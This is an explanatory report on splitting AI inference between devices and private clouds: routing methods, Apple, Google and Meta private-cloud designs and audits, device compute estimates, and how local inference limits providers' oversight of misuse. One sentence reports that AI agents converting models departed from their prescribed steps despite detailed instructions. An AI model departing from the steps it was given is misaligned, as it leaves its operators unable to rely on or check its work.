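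ExecuTorch also supports some hardware less fully than its advertising suggests. The ExecuTorch paper describes the modules for MediaTek, Samsung and Intel NPUs as still under active development, and its language-model tests on a Google Pixel cover only the CPU and GPU. PyTorch's *Introducing ExecuTorch 1.0* lists MediaTek support among the parts in alpha or beta. PyTorch promises that developers can switch hardware "with a single line change", and Nachin counts 14 supported types of hardware, but someone still has to write and maintain the software for each type.

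AI agents may reduce the effort that the remaining work takes. Su and colleagues, three of whom work at Qualcomm, gave agents instructions for four sets of tools and had them convert two vision models from PyTorch. The agents could get a model to working inference, fixing errors and rerunning tests along the way. They also departed from the prescribed steps, even with detailed instructions, so the team recommends automatic checks at every stage. The trials used 16-bit numbers and didn't measure speed, so they didn't test quantization or processor placement, the two steps where Shin found failures that produced no error message.

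## Splitting work between the device and a private cloud

A model on a phone can't handle every request, so Apple and Google send some to larger models on their servers. The software has to decide which requests to send and protect the messages, photos and documents sent with them. Private cloud inference is meant to provide that protection by using servers whose operator can't read or keep the user's data.

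### How a system decides where a request runs

The simplest method is a fixed rule that assigns each feature to a model on the device or on the server. Apple uses an on-device model for dictation, a server model for generating and editing images, and its largest server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, for complex reasoning and tasks that involve operating other software. A fixed rule takes no time to apply, but it sends even easy requests to the server if they belong to a server feature.

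An assistant needs a more flexible way to split work, because simple requests like "What is the capital of Peru?" and harder ones like "Plan a week in Peru for under $2,000" arrive through the same text box. According to *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026), the length of a request and similar clues correlate only weakly with whether the on-device model can answer it.

A classifier can predict the difficulty instead. *ConsRoute* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a laptop, a 14-billion-parameter model on a nearby server and a 32-billion-parameter model in a simulated cloud. The laptop's model first reads the prompt, which it would have to do anyway to answer locally. A 5-million-parameter network then uses that model's internal representation of the prompt to predict how closely the laptop model's answer would match those of the larger models.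 Requests with high scores stay on the laptop, those with middling scores go to the nearby server, and the rest go to the cloud. The cutoffs vary by type of request because a slightly different answer matters more in math than in casual conversation.

This routing step took about 21 milliseconds. Asking the small model to reason about where to send the request took 1.9 seconds and gave slightly worse results. On a scale where the small model alone is 0 and the cloud model alone is 100, the system scored at least 95 for quality, 60 to 65 for delay, and about 70 for cost.

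Another method is to let the small model try first and hand over if it seems unsure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Without Training*, had the small model answer each question several times under differently worded instructions. If four out of five answers match, the agreement θ is 0.8. The chance of sending the question to the cloud is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(λ − θ))),

where λ is the agreement at which the odds are even and γ sets how sharply they change. With λ = 0.7 and γ = 10, a question with an agreement of 0.8 has a 27% chance of going to the cloud, and one with 0.4 has a 95% chance. Raising λ sends more questions away, so an operator can adjust the share without retraining anything.

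The table shows the percentage of correct answers when a 3-billion-parameter model answered 70% of the questions and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, answered the rest.

| How the system chose what to send | MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K (school math) | ARC (science) | SQuAD (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.1 | 88.7 | 73.3 | 68.7 |
| The small model's stated confidence | 80.6 | 89.0 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
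| A trained classifier | 80.8 | 88.9 | 75.1 | 74.1 |
| Agreement between answers | 87.3 | 93.9 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

Agreement did best here, though its lead was smaller with some other small models. Its disadvantage is delay. The experiments ran on data-center GPUs, but a phone that generates 56 tokens per second would need about 11 seconds to write three 200-token answers before it could ask the cloud.

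In *Intern-Decision* (2026), handing some questions from a small model to a large one lost little accuracy. The small model answered 69 of 111 difficult questions (62%) and passed on the other 42. Together they got 97 right, compared with 99 for the large model alone and 82 for the small one. Passing on 42 questions at random would have given about 88 correct answers, so the small model's confidence was a useful guide to which ones to pass on. The estimated total time was less than half that of the large model alone. With only 111 questions, the true loss in accuracy could easily be several times larger or close to zero.

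A system can also split a single task. A phone could transcribe a 30-second recording and send only the text for summarizing. Uncompressed speech of that length is about 960 KB, while the transcript is less than 1 KB and doesn't reveal the speaker's voice. The phone could also search a year of messages and send only the three that seem relevant. But it might leave out something important, since it has to select what to send before it's clear what information the larger model will need.

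Switching from the phone to a server is harder partway through a conversation, because the KV cache for the earlier exchanges is on the phone. The server has to receive the whole conversation and process it again.

### Weighing quality, delay, cost and privacy

Koul (2026), in *HybridInfer*, turned the choice into a formula for a Samsung Galaxy S25+. The phone could answer with a 3-billion-parameter model on its GPU, or pass the request to a larger model on a local workstation or to GPT-4o in the cloud. In simplified form, each option gets

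score = quality − delay penalty − cost penalty − heat penalty + bonus for staying on the phone.

The next table applies the formula to Koul's average results for short and medium prompts. The phone took 28.5 seconds, while the cloud took 4.8 seconds and cost about half a cent. The example uses invented penalties of 0.2 for every 30 seconds of delay and 0.1 for every cent, and an invented bonus of 0.15 for keeping the data on the phone.

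| | Phone | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Delay | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| Cost | 0 | −0.05 |
| Privacy bonus | +0.15 | 0 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The request goes to the phone only because of the bonus, without which the phone would score 0.65. If the phone is hot, a heat penalty of 0.1 would lower its total to 0.70, and the request would go to the cloud. A penalty for battery use could also count against the phone, as it would have in the text-polishing test by Zou and colleagues.

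Koul's router learned to send every request off the phone when its training included no bonus for staying there. An experiment can't determine how large that bonus should be, because the answer depends on how much privacy and offline use matter. The company that writes the software usually makes that judgment. Mitchell (2026) notes in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud* that whoever controls the interface may control the routing, and that local inference moves costs to hardware and energy rather than removing them. A company that pays for the servers therefore has a reason to favor the phone, where the owner pays for the hardware and energy.

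With the bonus, the router kept 9% of requests on the phone. It scored 0.840 for quality, compared with 0.845 for the cloud alone, and cost a third as much but took three times as long. These results are weak evidence. The router finished only 87 of 180 planned runs because the phone's GPU software kept crashing, and its training data included just 11 requests answered on the phone. The quality score measures how similar an answer is to a reference text, and every option scored between 0.83 and 0.85, so the score barely separates good answers from mediocre ones.

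*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) estimated the savings on a much larger scale. It simulated a day of 80.2 million requests, split between small models on Macs with the M4 Max chip and a 235-billion-parameter model on Nvidia server GPUs. A perfect router would keep 80.7% of the requests local and cut energy use by 80.4%. A router that is right 80% of the time would save 64.3% of the energy and 59% of the cost. These savings come from using smaller models, since the Macs were less efficient than server chips at running the same model.

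A real router will sometimes send the small model questions that it answers incorrectly, but the simulation leaves out this important kind of error. It sends every misrouted request to the large model, so routing mistakes waste energy but never make an answer worse.

### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Apple launched its private cloud in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements for the system:

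- Stateless computation. A server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees. Technical limits enforce the protections, without relying on outside equipment such as load balancers.
- No privileged runtime access. Apple's staff can't bypass the protections, even to fix an outage.
- Non-targetability. An attacker can't go after one person's data without trying to break into the whole system.
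- Verifiable transparency. Researchers can check Apple's promises, and can confirm that the software they inspected is the software the servers run.

When an iPhone needs a server model to summarize a long contract, it first requests available servers. The request goes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A single-use credential shows that the request is authorized without identifying the user. Apple's load balancer then suggests a small group of servers, though it can't identify the user either.

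The phone next checks each server's attestation, a cryptographic proof of what hardware the server has and what software it is running. The proof includes a measurement of the software, a short string of digits calculated from the code. Changing a single byte of the code produces a different string. The phone compares the measurement with a public log of approved releases and rejects the server if the measurement isn't listed.

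The phone then encrypts the contract so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it. The rest of the data center's equipment handles the encrypted data but doesn't have the keys. If the phone encrypts each request for 10 servers out of 10,000, an attacker who takes over one server can read roughly one request in a thousand and can't choose whose requests those are.

One of the servers decrypts the contract, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. It has no remote login and no general-purpose logging, two common ways for staff to see user data on ordinary servers. The server also creates a new random key for its storage each time it restarts, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

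Apple publishes the software so that outsiders can look for flaws and check that it produces the measurement in the log. Nobody can remove a release from the log without detection. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry appears to publish the software, so a bad release could handle requests for weeks before outsiders could inspect it.

### The extension to Google Cloud

At first, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in data centers Apple controlled. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of it would run on Nvidia GPUs in Google Cloud. Of Apple's three server models, only AFM 3 Cloud Pro moved there.

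The move adds three companies that users have to trust. Google runs the data centers and supplies Titan, a security chip that checks each machine as it starts. Intel makes the processors, which isolate the memory holding a user's request from the rest of the machine. Nvidia makes the GPUs, which have to process the data unencrypted. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how Google combined these parts for Apple.

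Apple protects the system mainly by controlling the software. Its devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, so Google can't substitute its own. Apple also lets outsiders inspect the firmware and the host operating system, instead of relying only on Intel's and Nvidia's isolation. A permanent ledger lists all the Google hardware in the system, which makes it harder to add a tampered machine unnoticed.

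For any component that could leak user data, the attestation must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. A root of trust is the hardware used to verify everything above it. Someone who stole one company's signing key could forge only that company's part of the proof.

These measures work better against forged attestations than against a flaw or hidden channel in a chip that handles the data. Nvidia says its technology means that no one can look at users' data, "not even the system's builders". But Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), who audited Google's private cloud for the security company NCC Group, argue in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that whoever designs and builds the hardware can always extract data from it. Computing on encrypted data would avoid the problem, but known methods are far too slow for AI inference. The auditors' view is more convincing,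 because attestation can show that a chip is genuine but not that its maker designed it honestly.

In InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu asks what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. The design offers some protection because Google doesn't hold the keys to users' requests and has no right to approve software. An order to Apple, or one that exploited a hardware flaw, would be harder to guard against.

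Apple said it would phase in the protections over the summer preview and publish a fuller security guide later in the year.

### Google's and Meta's private clouds

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for phone features. Meta built Private Processing so WhatsApp could summarize messages and suggest replies without giving Meta access to encrypted chats. Both use a relay run by another company to hide the user's IP address, as Apple does, and both discard the data after use. The systems differ mainly in who checks the servers.

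| System | Hardware | Who checks the server's software | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, own data centers | Apple chips | The user's device, against a public log | Software images and some source code |
| Apple, Google Cloud | Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs, Google security chips | The user's device, which requires Apple's approval | Software images and an open-source host system |
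| Google | AMD processors, Google TPUs | Mostly Google's internal services | Published measurements and an audit summary |
| Meta | AMD processors, Nvidia GPUs | WhatsApp, against a log at Cloudflare | The log and two audit reports |

In Google's system, the phone checks that the server has access to a particular secret key. Google's internal services let the server use that key only after checking its attestation, so the phone relies on Google to do that check properly. Google promises in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) that outside experts will later be able to inspect the attestation evidence. For the first release, Google published measurements of its server programs, which show whether a program has changed but not what it does.

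Meta's design is closer to Apple's. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the app compares the server's measurements with a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and encrypts the messages for that server alone. Because Cloudflare keeps the log, it is harder for Meta to change the server's software unnoticed.

Meta's paper, updated in October 2026, also describes weaknesses in the hardware. Meta's Nvidia H100 GPUs do not encrypt their memory or the links between them, though reading either would require physical access and specialized equipment. AMD's protection also does not cover some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as patterns of memory use.

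### What the audits found

NCC Group spent 100 person-days on Google's system. The most notable problems that Anderson and colleagues list were all rated low. One was that, under certain conditions, the timing of messages through the relay might reveal who sent a request. Google replied that the large number of users makes this difficult in practice. The audit didn't cover the AMD platform or the phone apps.

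The auditors concluded that the system gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organization could still choose to expose user data. They considered this unavoidable because Google designs the chips, runs the servers and controls the service that authorizes them.

Meta hired two firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, to test WhatsApp's Private Processing system before launch. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the work, according to its *Public Report* (2025). Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, 8 of them high severity. One serious problem was that the app couldn't verify that an attestation was recent, and a valid but old attestation is weak evidence of a server's current state. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 49 findings across the two audits.

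Meta fixed the flaws that undermined its privacy model, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The general lesson was that attackers may be able to exploit anything the attestation doesn't measure or the software doesn't check. The counts don't show that Google's system is safer than Meta's, because the audits covered different components.

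New flaws also turn up in the processors. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record a vulnerability in Intel's isolation firmware in February 2026 and another affecting AMD's isolation technology in April. Apple's extension relies on the Intel technology, while Google's and Meta's systems rely on AMD's. The notices include no reports of anyone using these flaws to steal data, but such flaws are why a private cloud needs updates after its audit.

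### What a user can verify

The simplest way to test whether a feature can run on the device is to switch on airplane mode and see if it still works on new input. This doesn't show where the feature runs when the phone is online, because the software may then use a larger model in the cloud.

Some systems also keep a record of requests sent to the cloud. Pixel phones list requests to Private AI Compute in their network logs, WhatsApp offers transparency reports in the app, and iPhones can produce a report of requests sent to Private Cloud Compute. These records come from the companies that run the services, so ordinary users have to trust that they are complete. A researcher can check them against the phone's network traffic, which shows when the phone contacts a server even though the contents are encrypted.

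Users can't easily find out which data center handled a request. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked Apple what evidence there is of where a request ran, and whether apps for regulated businesses can keep data in one region. InfoQ reported in June that Apple and Google had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved. Attestation alone doesn't show where a request ran, because it identifies a machine's hardware and software rather than its location.

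Users can't check the attestation by hand. The phone checks it automatically, and researchers can examine whether the phone's software does so correctly. Even a perfect check shows only that the server is running the approved program, which may still have bugs. The operator also can't search requests for signs of an attack or misuse, because it can't read them.

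## How much AI inference can run on devices

Four quantities are relevant to how much AI could move out of the data center: the number of devices with an NPU, their combined peak compute, the share of requests they process locally, and the share of all inference compute they supply. People often conflate these, even though a billion phones can contain NPUs while servers still handle nearly every difficult question.

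### Devices with an NPU

There appears to be no public count of all devices with an NPU, but iPhones alone account for around a billion. Apple has built an NPU into every new iPhone chip since 2017, so nearly every iPhone in use has one, as Bryngelson points out. Apple and Samsung each had more than a billion active phones in 2025, according to data from the market research firm Counterpoint in TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Installed Base Grows 2% in 2025*. Apple's better-known figure of 2.5 billion active devices covers all its products, so it isn't a count of NPUs.

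Far fewer phones can run a useful language model. Counterpoint Research put total shipments of "GenAI-capable" phones, which first appeared in late 2023, at over 500 million by the third quarter of 2025 and projected a billion by the same quarter of 2026. iClarified (2026) gives Apple and Samsung 44% of all active phones, with Samsung at about a fifth, which implies more than 4 billion phones worldwide. Even if all of the projected billion were still in use, they would make up about a quarter of that total.

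The share of new phones that can run generative AI is rising, but the memory shortage is slowing the increase. Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) forecasts an increase from 36% in 2025, while total phone shipments fall by 13.9% to 1.08 billion. Shipments of these phones would therefore grow only from about 450 million to 490 million. Laptops add much less. Gartner (2025) projected 77.8 million "AI PCs" for 2025, or 31% of the PC market, and a 55% share in 2026, but that was before memory prices rose sharply.

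### Combined peak compute

In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips have the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, which are common in servers. The estimate covers dedicated accelerators from five large designers, so it leaves out phones and laptops.

An H100 peaks at about 1,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS) in FP16 and 2,000 in INT8. The table uses those rates to convert rough device counts into H100 equivalents. The iPhone row uses an assumed average slightly below the M1's 12 TOPS. The second row uses the 35 TOPS that Saad-Falcon and colleagues list for the iPhone 16 Pro, and the third uses Microsoft's 40 TOPS minimum, which many AI PCs don't reach.

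| Group | Devices | Assumed peak per device | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones in use | 1 billion | 10 trillion (FP16) | 10 million |
| GenAI-capable phones, projected for late 2026 | 1 billion | 35 trillion (INT8) | 17.5 million |
| AI PCs shipped in 2025 | 77.8 million | 40 trillion (INT8) | 1.6 million |

The first two rows overlap because both include newer iPhones. Either estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more, but the world's phones have roughly as much theoretical peak compute as the data-center chips in Epoch's count. Data centers are growing fast, however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months.

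The comparison doesn't reflect actual use, because a phone normally serves only its owner and is idle nearly all the time. Suppose a billion people each generated 10,000 tokens a day with a 3-billion-parameter model, which is probably far more than most would want. Their phones would perform 6 × 10²² operations a day, which about 700 H100s could match at peak speed. Real servers run well below their peak, so the number needed might be several thousand, still a tiny part of 15 million.

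Owners could in theory lend out their idle phones for AI inference. The phone in the earlier energy calculation would last about 4.4 hours on battery power if it generated text continuously. Running it while it charges overnight removes the battery limit but not the overheating that Zou and colleagues measured.

Slow connections also keep phones from working together on a large model the way server GPUs can. If ten phones in different homes each held a tenth of a model's layers, each phone would have to pass on a list of perhaps 8,192 numbers for every token, or 16 KB in 16 bits. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, that takes 7 milliseconds, and network delay might add 30. Ten handovers then take 0.37 seconds, so the group generates fewer than three tokens per second, even if the computing takes no time. For a 1,000-token prompt, each handover involves 16 MB and takes almost seven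 seconds.

### The share of requests and the share of compute

No one seems to have published the share of AI requests processed on devices. Apple and Google could estimate it for their own systems, but outsiders have only qualitative evidence. In *Agents at the Edge*, a slide presentation from the market research firm IDC, Mainelli and Ma (2026) conclude that the first wave of AI devices "didn't shift much inference from the cloud". They attribute this to disappointing features, app developers who didn't adopt NPUs, cost savings that never appeared and the far better quality of cloud models. They give no numbers for the shift.

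The share of AI requests that devices handle also depends on what counts as a request. Devices may already handle the majority if every face unlock and photo adjustment counts, but they probably handle only a small share of questions to an assistant.

No one has measured the local share of inference compute either, but it is almost certainly much lower than the local share of requests. Suppose devices answer 80 of every 100 requests, using a 3-billion-parameter model and 500 tokens each. The cloud answers the other 20, which are harder, using a model with 100 billion active parameters and 5,000 tokens each. At two operations per parameter per token, the devices do 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations and the cloud does 2 × 10¹⁶, so the devices do about 1% of the compute.

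### How many questions local models can answer

The evidence on what devices could answer is better. For *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford and Together AI collected just over a million questions that each need a single reply. About half were real ChatGPT prompts, nearly all the rest were reasoning problems, and the remaining 38,500 came from two tests of expert knowledge. The team ran more than 20 models with up to 20 billion active parameters on hardware ranging from an Apple desktop to server GPUs.

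For 88.7% of the questions in the study, at least one local model gave a correct answer. Reaching that figure in practice would require a perfect method of choosing a model for each question. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.3% correctly, up from 48.7% for the best local model of 2024 and 23.2% for the best of 2023.

Surprisingly, the local models as a group beat the cloud models on three of the four sets of questions. This is because there were many local models to choose from and only three cloud models.

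The study's figures for reasoning problems don't agree. In the main results, 88.3% of the large reasoning set was solved by at least one local model, but a table in the appendix gives 63.0%. Averaging that with the table's 98.4% for chat gives 80.7%, the same share that the study's routing simulation kept local. The lower figures probably come from a smaller group of models. They are more realistic, because few people would keep 20 models on a laptop.

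The standard for chat was also fairly lenient. A local model's answer passed if a language model rated it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, an open model that scored lower than the best closed models on the reasoning tests.

"Local" in this study means a powerful desktop, a Mac Studio with 128 GB of memory. That was enough to hold GPT-OSS-120B, which takes up about 60 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The team tested much smaller models on an iPhone 16 Pro. Qwen3-4B, stored at 4 bits per parameter, answered 38% of a sample of questions correctly on the phone and took 37 seconds per question. On the Mac it scored 44.5% and took 3.5 seconds.

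### How far a gaming GPU lags behind the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that fit on one high-end gaming GPU take 6 to 12 months to match the best model available anywhere. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For example, EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

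Epoch warns that the lag in everyday use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with that.

For Nvidia's RTX 5090, a GPU with 32 GB of fast memory, Epoch assumed 4-bit weights and a context of 8,000 tokens, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. Some reasoning models generate 20,000 tokens per answer. With answers that long, the KV cache grows from 6.6 to 15 GiB, and by the same arithmetic the largest model that fits would have about 25 billion parameters.

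Epoch's data end in August 2025, and Epoch doesn't appear to have updated this estimate. Its 2026 figures are for open-weight models of any size, which have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026, according to its index of overall capability. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months. The strongest open-weight models are usually far too large for one gaming GPU, so the lag for home users is presumably longer than four months.

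### Long tasks and ordinary hardware

Both estimates rest mostly on short exchanges. Saad-Falcon and colleagues removed prompts longer than 32,000 characters (roughly 8,000 tokens) from their chat data, which excludes the large documents and codebases that people now give to cloud models. By the earlier memory calculation, a context of 128,000 tokens would nearly fill 16 GB of memory on a phone, even with a small model.

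Agents, which work through many steps and use other software, are harder still for local hardware. The Stanford team ran a small test of 245 agent tasks. MiniMax-M2.5, an open model compressed to fit the Mac's 128 GB of memory, completed 37.5% of the tasks that involved typing commands into a computer. The same model on a server with eight H100s completed 39.7%, but the Mac took 11 times as long. The small loss of accuracy is encouraging, although it doesn't show how the Mac would compare with a stronger cloud-only model.

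An AI agent running on a phone would struggle to work for hours, whereas a cloud agent can do so even after its user has switched the phone off. At the speed and energy use that Cai and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-parameter model, writing 100,000 tokens would take about 1.7 hours and use nearly half of an 85,000-joule battery. This estimate assumes the phone never slows down from heat and leaves out the energy for reading files and web pages.

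### What batching does to the cost

Batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together, is the cloud's main economic advantage. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured its effect on Nvidia's B200 server GPU. Running Qwen3-8B on 64 questions at once instead of one cut the energy per question from 6,449 joules to 548. Power rose from 255 to 883 watts, which implies that the GPU took about 40 seconds to produce 64 answers, compared with about 25 seconds for one.

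By the study's figures, the B200 with batching gave about 28 times as many correct answers per joule as an M4 Max running the same model for a single user. The measurements cover only the processors, not a data center's cooling. But the iPhone, running the 4-bit Qwen3-4B, got about as many correct answers per joule as the B200 did with a model twice the size. The server could run the smaller model too, probably with less energy than the phone, but a company that pays for the server may still prefer to run the model on the phone.

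Falling cloud prices weaken the case for buying expensive local hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If prices fall fivefold each year, someone who spends $240 on cloud models this year and is content with the same quality would spend $48 next year and about $10 the year after. The total would never exceed $300, whereas the extra memory for a 70-billion-parameter model on a Mac Studio costs about $1,300. Local models also improve, so the same memory holds a better model each year, but that doesn't reduce what a buyer pays for the memory now.

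A shortage of cloud capacity could slow or reverse the fall in prices. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. By November, Epoch estimated that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Efficiency gains are therefore easing the shortage, but they may not be enough.

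Qualcomm, which sells the chips in Samsung Galaxy S24 phones, promotes a study comparing the cost of generative AI on those phones with the cost on Nvidia GPUs rented through Google Colab (Qualcomm, 2025). Colab runs individual users' programs rather than a busy chatbot, so the cloud figures probably miss much of the benefit of batching.

### What pulls work each way

Offline use is the clearest reason to run a model locally, because a cloud model, however good, needs a connection. Privacy is also a strong reason, though less so for people who trust the design of private clouds. Running locally reduces delay only for short jobs, such as dictation and typing suggestions, by avoiding a trip to a server. A long answer arrives sooner from a server that generates text faster.

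AI agents create reasons to run inference both on the device and in the cloud. As Mitchell points out, an agent that reads email and searches files all day costs far more to run in the cloud than a chatbot that answers a few questions. It also needs access to private data on the device. But many of its tasks need a stronger model than the device can hold. Mainelli and Ma expect devices to coordinate agents and process sensor data, while the cloud does the heavy reasoning. If they are right, laptops could run much more AI software without taking over much inference from the cloud.

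Companies that sell local AI make bolder forecasts. Ramin Hasani, who runs the small-model developer Liquid AI, said at a Qualcomm event in September 2026 that the world produces over 2 billion processors a year that can run foundation models (안, 2026, *다음 물결은 로컬AI...질문에 반응하지 않고 선제적 실행*). He wants Liquid AI's models on half of all devices by 2029. Phones now last almost four years, so most phones in use in 2029 will have been sold from 2026 onward. Fewer than half of the phones sold in 2026 are GenAI-capable. Even if that share rises quickly, Liquid AI would need its models on most of the phones that can run one, where they would compete with the models Apple and Google already install. An installed model also counts towards the target even if the device's owner never uses it.

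## What local inference means for oversight

A company that runs an AI model in its own data center can watch how people use it and step in to stop misuse, but it can't do this when someone else runs the model on a laptop. How much this matters depends on which models people run locally, who controls the weights and how much harm a model small enough to run on a laptop can do.

### What cloud providers can do

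When someone asks a cloud model to write malware, the provider can usually link the account to billing details and sometimes to identity documents. It can block the request with a filter, log it, look for similar ones, and limit or close the account. If a court orders it to, the provider can hand over the records it still has. If many users have found the same weakness in the model, the provider can fix it for everyone at once.

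In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 controls on inference at four large providers and found that 15 relied on technology already in commercial use. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI kept logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, though some customers could opt out. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 controls adequate against a user with few resources, but only 3 adequate against a user with a state's resources. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgment, though a second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five.

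Even so, providers do catch some state-backed users. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a February 2024 report in which Microsoft and OpenAI described attempts by such groups, including some from Russia and North Korea, to use GPT-4 to research software vulnerabilities and to deceive people.

A provider can also withdraw a model completely. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The shutdown also stopped many harmless uses.

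Companies that rent out computing power see less than companies that run models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers help governments by securing AI systems, keeping records of large customers, verifying what those customers do, and cutting off any that break the rules. Billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training or running a model and how much compute the customer uses, but they don't show what the model's users ask for.

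*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why computing power is a good point of control for AI. Large data centers are easy to detect, few companies make their chips, and governments can count those chips and deny access to them. The paper advises governments to leave consumer hardware such as phones and laptops out of these controls, partly to protect privacy. It also acknowledges that the controls can't reliably reach the hardware that runs small models.

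### The argument that oversight will shrink

Sokhansanj argues that both technical safeguards and AI laws assume, often without saying so, that models run in data centers. In outline, the argument is:

1. Oversight of how people use AI relies on the powers of the companies that run it.
2. These companies have no such powers over a downloaded model on someone's own machine.
3. More inference is moving to people's own machines.
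4. Oversight will therefore cover less of how people use AI.

The conclusion is right in the sense that providers will be able to examine a smaller share of requests. But harm won't necessarily rise in proportion, and each premise needs some qualification.

Some oversight comes from outside the companies that provide models. Fraud is a crime whichever computer generated the email, and banks, social networks and the police can act on it without seeing the prompt. Rules based on computing power lose little when inference moves to devices, because they mostly concern training. Ansari compared the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference. The main loss is in model companies' own monitoring.

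The growth of local inference is also a poor measure of lost oversight. No one has measured the local share of inference, though Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) argues that idle accelerators in American laptops and other devices could take on a lot of work. If phones took over all dictation and email summaries, the local share would jump, but providers would lose sight of almost no dangerous use. A person who wants to avoid monitoring can already use an open-weight model, even if everyone else stays in the cloud. The capability of such models changes over time.

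### Control depends on the weights, not the chip

A developer loses control of a downloaded model because the user has the weights, whatever processor the model runs on. The same model can run on an NPU, a gaming GPU or a rented server, so removing every NPU from the market would do very little to restore oversight.

The table compares what the company behind a model can do in five situations.

| Where the model runs | See misuse | Refuse requests | Cut off one user | Fix or withdraw the model |
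|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud service | Yes, unless the customer has opted out of logging | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private cloud | No | Yes, with built-in filters | Difficult, because requests are anonymous | Yes |
| Apple's or Google's built-in model | Normally no | Yes, with filters on the device | Difficult, because it can't see the requests | Yes, through updates |
| Open weights on a rented server | No | Only through training, which users can undo | No, but the server's owner can | No |
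| Open weights on the user's own machine | No | Only through training, which users can undo | No | No |

Apple's and Google's built-in models run locally, but the companies still decide what the models will answer and when to replace them. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), which audits AI features from Apple, Google and Microsoft, argues that running a model locally determines only where the computation takes place, not who selects the data the model receives, what the system stores or how an update might change its powers.

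A company that moved all its users to a private cloud could no longer search their requests for misuse, even if all inference stayed in its data centers.

### How long the strongest models stay in data centers

Training a frontier model is far beyond any personal device. At 10 trillion operations per second, a phone would need about 317,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough compute to train such a model would cost at least $100 million. People could in theory pool their machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes impressive progress since early 2024 in spreading training across many sites, possibly including consumer GPUs, but says it is unclear how far this will scale.

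However, Ansari estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by roughly a factor of three per year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, in about two years. A model can also make up for less training by using more compute on each answer, which none of these thresholds include.

Sastry and colleagues reply that as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, a few companies with very large data centers will have the best ones, and governments can regulate those companies. On this view, controls on compute can delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts instead that the returns from extra training compute will diminish, so that even people with little money or hardware may end up with models close to the best.

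Recent evidence, including Epoch AI's estimates, suggests that cloud models, which can be monitored, lead capable local models by months, or perhaps a year or two. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the top eight models on one leaderboard in October were all closed. But Raffel, in *Small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, points out that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs at a useful speed on a MacBook Pro, scores about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a broad index.

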